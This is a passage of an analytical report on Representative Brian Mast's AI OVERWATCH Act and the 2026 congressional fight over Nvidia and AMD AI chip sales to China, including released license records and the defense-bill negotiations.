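The committee approved the bill on January 21 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. The three holdouts were Republicans. Rich McCormick of Georgia, who voted no, had said a week earlier that he was glad China could buy the chips, because the sales would keep American technology the standard. Andy Barr of Kentucky also voted no, although he had called the AI race "the defining competition of the century" at Mast's hearing. Neither gave a reason at the meeting. Issa, who worried about turning Congress into a regulator, voted present.

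Other Republicans defended the bill much as Mast had. Warren Davidson of Ohio said the bill was not "anti Trump" because it "implements the offensive plan President Trump has laid out," according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*. He accused influencers of spreading lies on behalf of foreign governments and corporate lobbyists, and Huizenga alleged that people were "literally being paid" to oppose the bill.

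Mast said the administration had given him technical assistance on the bill. Axios linked that assistance to one change in the text, which let the executive branch add countries to the bill's list of adversaries. The assistance shows that some officials were willing to work with Mast, but it is weak evidence that the White House wanted the bill, because agencies often help Congress draft bills they do not support and Sacks had attacked this one the previous week.

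Amo proposed a "sense of Congress" amendment, a statement of opinion without legal force, on the dangers of H200 sales. The committee now had to decide whether to criticize Trump's decision itself. Mast had just told Sacks that he advised against those sales, and he had warned for a week about what Nvidia's chips would do for the Chinese military. But he opposed the amendment, saying it disregarded the bill's security conditions, and Republicans voted it down.

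His objection has some merit. The bill would allow H200 sales that met its conditions, so an unqualified statement that such sales are dangerous would not have fit it well. Still, nearly all the Republicans who rejected Amo's statement were willing to interfere with Trump's decision by supporting a bill that would cancel any H200 licenses already issued.

### The February and June speeches

Mast kept to this approach after the vote. On February 3, he said at an event hosted by the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, that the goal was "no Chinese military end-users" and that his committee would work to write such limits into law, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026).

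He gave a fuller version that month to the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group. He said Congress normally had no business telling chip companies where to sell, but these chips were for real wars, not video games. His examples were swarms of attack drones in Ukraine and AI systems that could look for gaps in American missile defenses. He said he would not sell China a fighter jet or an Abrams tank, but he was less firm about the most advanced chips, saying the country should be "thinking very seriously" before selling them.

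At the end, Mast asked the audience to take the argument from "other leaders in the Administration" if they would not take it from him. He quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on how AI would change warfare. He also said that Bessent had called the Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, useless if Chinese AI could get around it, according to the Ripon Society's *Saying America is in an AI Arms Race, Mast Leads Effort*. Bessent was an awkward choice because he had defended the H20 sales the previous summer, which Mast did not mention.

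On June 25 Mast appeared with Senator Banks at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. According to the transcript in the institute's *Securing America’s AI Advantage* (2026), he said they were trying to write into law "exactly" what the administration had put forward, which he attributed to Trump, Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and CIA Director John Ratcliffe. By then he was also kinder to Nvidia, calling it "a great American story."

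Mast accepted that Huang could beat Huawei in the Chinese market but did not think this would be a victory for the United States, because China would then have all the computing power it needed. He compared the chip sales to selling China Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter, which would also bring in revenue for research but which the United States does not do. This argument directly answered the administration's economic case for the sales, though he addressed it to Huang.

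The moderator, Michael Sobolik, then asked what else the Trump administration should do on AI. Mast replied, "I'm not going to give you another thing." He said the administration had the right blueprint, which was to keep chips from Chinese military users, block remote access, withhold chipmaking tools and serve American buyers first. When he came to the H200, he did not say who had approved it, only that "somebody" might want to sell that chip now and Blackwell later.

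Banks was somewhat blunter. He attributed "mixed messages" to the competing advisers around Trump and hoped the president would never send China high-end chips, "if any chips at all." He wanted no flexibility on this, while Mast, whose own bill would ban Blackwell sales, warned that overly rigid controls could do damage.

### How far the bill carries out Trump's policy

Mast's claim to be carrying out Trump's policy is strongest for Blackwell chips, which the administration already barred from China. Writing that ban into law would not reverse anything Trump had done, though Sacks could object that it would limit the president's discretion.

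The claim does not hold for the H200. Trump announced that sale himself, and his officials wrote a rule to allow it. The bill would cancel any licenses they granted under that rule. Sacks argued for the sales and Nvidia asked for them, but neither had the power to approve one. On the day of the vote, the House Foreign Affairs Committee quoted Mast as saying that companies like Nvidia were "requesting" to sell millions of chips to Chinese military companies. Mast spoke of advice and requests but left out Trump's decision to approve the sales.

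Mast could repeat the administration's stated goal of "no Chinese military end-users" while meaning a much stricter policy. In June he compared chips in China to a water supply that serves civilians and soldiers alike, and said he assumed that any chip sold for civilian use would also reach the military. On that view, no Chinese buyer could qualify, and a ban on military users would amount to a ban on all sales. The administration did not read its rule this way, since it expected to approve buyers. When a Democrat raised military uses of the H200 in January, Kratsios answered that China already had chips capable of that work.

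### Why he avoided criticizing Trump

In his "Dominate" interview in December, Mast expressed confidence in the White House and raised no objection to the sale, but by mid-January he was advising against it. He may have changed his mind, but he introduced his bill on December 19, probably only days after the interview, and a bill that detailed was unlikely to have been a sudden reaction. Searches found no statement from him that his view had changed. He may simply have become more open about his opposition once Sacks attacked the bill.

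Mast may also have agreed with Trump on the aim and differed only on the means, which fits his record fairly well. He had praised the administration for tightening controls in September 2025, before the H200 was in dispute, and his argument that earlier restrictions had widened the American lead gave him a substantive reason to credit Trump. His case against Huang's strategy also started from the goal of American dominance that he had described in December. But he could have shared Trump's aim and still said that Trump chose badly. Pottinger did so while crediting Trump's first-term controls, but Mast did not, even when Sobolik invited him to name something missing.

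Political caution explains this restraint better. Mast needed Republican votes, and he needed Trump's signature unless two-thirds of both chambers would override a veto. The influencers mainly charged that his bill would weaken the president, and open criticism of Trump would have made that charge more believable. Mast's posts about Huang show that he did not usually avoid conflict. McCaul and Davidson chose their words similarly, and Moolenaar had presented his December objection as a defense of Trump's first-term record. This suggests that the incentives came from the party as much as from Mast.

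No source quotes Mast or an aide describing this as a tactic, so the evidence is indirect. Mast could also have sincerely agreed about the aim, and the two explanations together account for more of what he said than either does alone. The approach worked well in committee, where all but three of the Republicans who voted backed the bill. It did not win over Sacks, and Steve Scalise, the majority leader whose support mattered most for a vote in the full House, had not taken a position by the day of the committee vote.

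## License disclosures and the defense bill, June to December 2026

### Two routes into the defense bill

In late June 2026 Mast tried to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in it is much more likely to become law than one that needs its own votes. Mast offered his amendment, dated June 27, to the text before the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor. Besides the licensing rules, the amendment would require the defense secretary to report every year on how the Chinese military uses AI and exploits its access to American chips.

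The sources found do not show what became of the amendment. By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The House bill probably did not include Mast's text. In November a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026), placed the measure in the Senate's package and did not mention a House counterpart.

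Senator Banks had more success in mid-July, when the senators managing the defense bill put his version into their manager's amendment, a bundle of changes that Senate leaders negotiate in advance. The amendment also included the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track their AI chips abroad, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Banks announced that he had "secured" his bill's place in the defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). His announcement was somewhat premature. The day before, Democrats had voted against starting debate on the defense bill because of its cost and the Iran war, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026).

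Banks's version placed weaker requirements on the administration than Mast's did. It shortened the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months. It also changed what BIS would have to certify before licensing a weaker chip. Under Mast's June text, BIS must certify that the buyer does not assist the Chinese military, even indirectly, and that the sale will not reduce the American lead in computing power. Banks's summary instead lists certifications that exports will not undermine US supply, divert factory capacity, violate existing controls on users, or help unauthorized parties use the chips remotely.

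These conditions are close to those in BIS's January rule, so officials who trusted that rule could sign the certifications without much difficulty. Banks, like Mast, presented the bill as writing Trump's policy into law, and that description fits Banks's version better than Mast's. Banks's summary does not mention the most disruptive part of Mast's text, which would cancel existing licenses and freeze new ones until the administration submitted an AI strategy.

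### Huang's departure and return

In early November, news outlets reported that Jensen Huang had a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing has denied that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

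The allegations made Nvidia much more awkward for Republicans to defend. On November 12 House Speaker Mike Johnson said he favored limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress" on it. Mast had lacked that kind of support from House leaders in January, when Scalise would not take a position on his bill.

Huang resigned the same day. Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, after Trump assured the directors that Huang posed no risk to national security, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do," according to *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress as lawmakers move forward* (PBS News, 2026).

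Mast ran the House inquiry with Moolenaar and Rick Crawford of Arkansas, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee. They first asked Huang for a closed-door briefing in early November. On November 12 they wrote to him again, and also to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and to Kessler at BIS. They also promoted their legislation, calling the case "a prime example" of why Congress should pass the AI OVERWATCH Act and three other chip bills in the NDAA, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026).

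The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on November 17 that Huang and Teter had agreed to transcribed interviews (*Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress*, 2026). The chairmen later confirmed the dates as December 1 and 2 but gave no date for Kessler.

The Commerce Department was also under pressure from inside the administration. Reuters reported that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out, while lawmakers criticized the refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. On November 16, BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from leasing Nvidia computing power in third countries, a gap that Mast's bill had left open. BIS said the Treasury Department and the White House National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Agencies don't usually disclaim their own regulations, and the statement suggests Commerce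 had lost some control of chip policy.

### What the license records contained

On November 19 Mast's committee published records of license applications for AI chip sales to China. The Export Control Reform Act normally keeps such applications confidential, but a committee can release them if it decides that withholding them is contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) presented the release as Mast's use of "his authorities." But committee members had voted for it that day, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history.

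Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million chips. BIS approved 879,868, about one in four, for export from December 2025 through May 2026. Tencent and its subsidiaries could receive 150,000 of them, Alibaba 75,000, the search company Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) and Inquisitr. These four allotments add up to 272,000 chips, or 31% of those approved.

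All four companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Bloomberg Law reported that the department added some of the buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses, which is a fair defense of those sales. That defense does not apply to Tencent, the largest of the four, which the department had listed in January 2025. At his hearing a year later, Mast described Tencent and Alibaba as contractors for the Chinese military. BIS evidently did not think its condition on military users excluded either company.

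The total combines Nvidia and AMD products, including the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X, so it overstates how many H200s BIS approved. Searches found no breakdown by model. The count starts in December 2025, so it would leave out H20 exports licensed for the months before. The total is very close to the roughly 900,000 H200-equivalents that Khawam calculated as the limit under BIS's 50% cap. BIS may have approved sales nearly up to the cap, or the match may be a coincidence, since the cap applies to each chip separately.

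EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries were labeled "approved, not shipped" as of May 11 and that the records do not confirm any deliveries. Nvidia did ship some chips. It told the Washington Examiner that its "limited shipments" were legal and authorized, and it reported $2.4 billion in revenue from the H200 and related chips in China for its latest quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. The total shipped depends on the actual price and on sales in other quarters, but it was probably a small part of what BIS had allowed.

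Beijing seems to have been the main reason sales were limited. The analyst Patrick Moorhead told CNBC that it had not authorized imports, which fits its earlier resistance to the H20. The records are therefore good evidence of how much computing power the administration was willing to let China buy, but not of how much China received. If Beijing had relaxed its limits in the spring, Nvidia could have shipped several times as many chips without seeking further approval from BIS.

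Mast drew attention to two other companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, which Nvidia had named in its applications. The committee's announcement called them "possible" fronts for chip smuggling, but Mast said, "Both are fake companies." The New York Times had reported that they had empty offices and connections to companies under national security sanctions. Neither company replied to CNBC. Mast said it would be "of tremendous concern" if BIS had approved sales involving them, but he did not claim that it had.

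The committee also found that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low." If every buyer got the same rating, BIS could not have learned much from it.

Commerce and Nvidia defended the process. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that several agencies take part in licensing decisions and that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals. John Rizzo of Nvidia said the review had taken more than half a year, with "strict conditions and limited volumes," and that the company had since stopped shipping H200s to China. AMD said it follows US export controls.

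Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, thought that approving one chip in four did not look careless. But Chris McGuire, the former US official, doubted that Commerce had done "any serious national security review," given how many of the chips were for companies on the military list. McGuire has the better argument, although he spoke of chips "sent to China" when the records only show approvals. The approval rate is weaker evidence of scrutiny than the choice of buyers, because a company can ask for more chips than it expects to get.

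### Whom Mast blamed

The disclosure was Mast's sharpest move yet against the administration's handling of the sales. In January he had defended BIS's safeguards against Democratic criticism, but now he was publishing the agency's approvals and pointing out which buyers the Pentagon considered military companies. He directed his complaints at BIS and Nvidia, however, not at the president who had announced the sales.

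Mast kept to this after Huang's return, though it was harder because Trump had publicly associated himself with the board's decision. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Statement on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026), Mast, Moolenaar and Crawford did not mention Trump. They said that the board's "brief internal investigation" and the reinstatement did not "erase the national security threats," and they wanted answers about smuggling and about Nvidia products reaching the Chinese military.

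After the interviews in early December, Mast criticized Huang for repeatedly saying that he did not know or could not remember. Mast said Nvidia's counsel had answered directly but that the counsel's account did not match Huang's, according to EconoTimes' *Mast Says Nvidia's China Business Raises Wider U.S. Security Questions* (2026). Searches found no criticism of Trump by Mast in November or December, and no comment from him on Trump's part in bringing Huang back.

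Other members of his committee were willing to go further. Michael McCaul, who had avoided mentioning the H200 in January, said when asked on television on November 29 that he didn't think Trump's intervention was appropriate, according to ABC News' *'I don't think it was'* (2026). McCaul had decided not to run again, so he had less to lose than Mast did by criticizing Trump. The committee's Democrats addressed the president directly, as the title of their *House Democrats Demand Answers from Trump on NVIDIA* (2026) shows.

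### The version agreed in December

On December 3 Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act into the final defense bill. He had not signaled support for them before, according to a Politico passage quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills, so only his approval was still needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

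Scott then chaired a public hearing with Huang, who acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to lobby against his bill and then claiming to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

Congressional leaders expected to release the defense package within days. Searches found no published text or vote by December 5, so the comparison below uses Banks's July summary and press reports for the Senate version.

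| | Mast's June text | Senate version, as described |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | Banned with no expiry; BIS may not change the thresholds until 24 months after the AI strategy | Banned for at least 18 months |
| H200 and similar chips | 30-day review, 60 in summer; Congress may pass a joint resolution | 30-day window for Congress to block licenses |
| Existing licenses | Canceled | No reported change |
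| Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Not covered | Covered, in language backed by Senator Dave McCormick |

If the ban's 18 months begin when the bill becomes law in December, they will end around June 2028, while Trump is still president. His administration could then allow Blackwell sales by changing its own rules. Under Mast's text, the 24 months would have started only when Congress received the AI strategy, so any strategy submitted after January 20, 2027, would have kept the ban in place for the rest of Trump's term.

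The silence about existing licenses could also matter. If the final text does not cancel them, Nvidia may be able to resume shipping under approvals BIS has already given, and Congress could review only new ones. That exception could be large, because few of the approved chips seem to have left the country. Nvidia has stopped these shipments and told investors to expect no revenue from China, but either Nvidia or Beijing could change its position.

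How Congress would block a license is also unclear. Banks's April bill left out the joint resolution, though the negotiators may have restored it. Either way, Trump could veto the result. On remote access, by contrast, the Senate version is stricter than Mast's and would put into law a restriction the administration had just adopted by rule.

The White House had taken no public position when the bill entered the Senate package in July, and did not comment when Reuters asked in November. Searches found no later statement. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors the chip bills, told Reuters that their remaining hurdle was "getting the White House onboard." He thought siding with Nvidia after the November allegations would hurt the White House.

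An earlier chip measure failed at this stage in 2025. The Senate had passed Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips, but Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to have it removed from the final defense bill. Stopping the new measure with a veto would be harder, since Trump would have to reject the whole defense bill, and Congress overrode him when he did that in December 2020.
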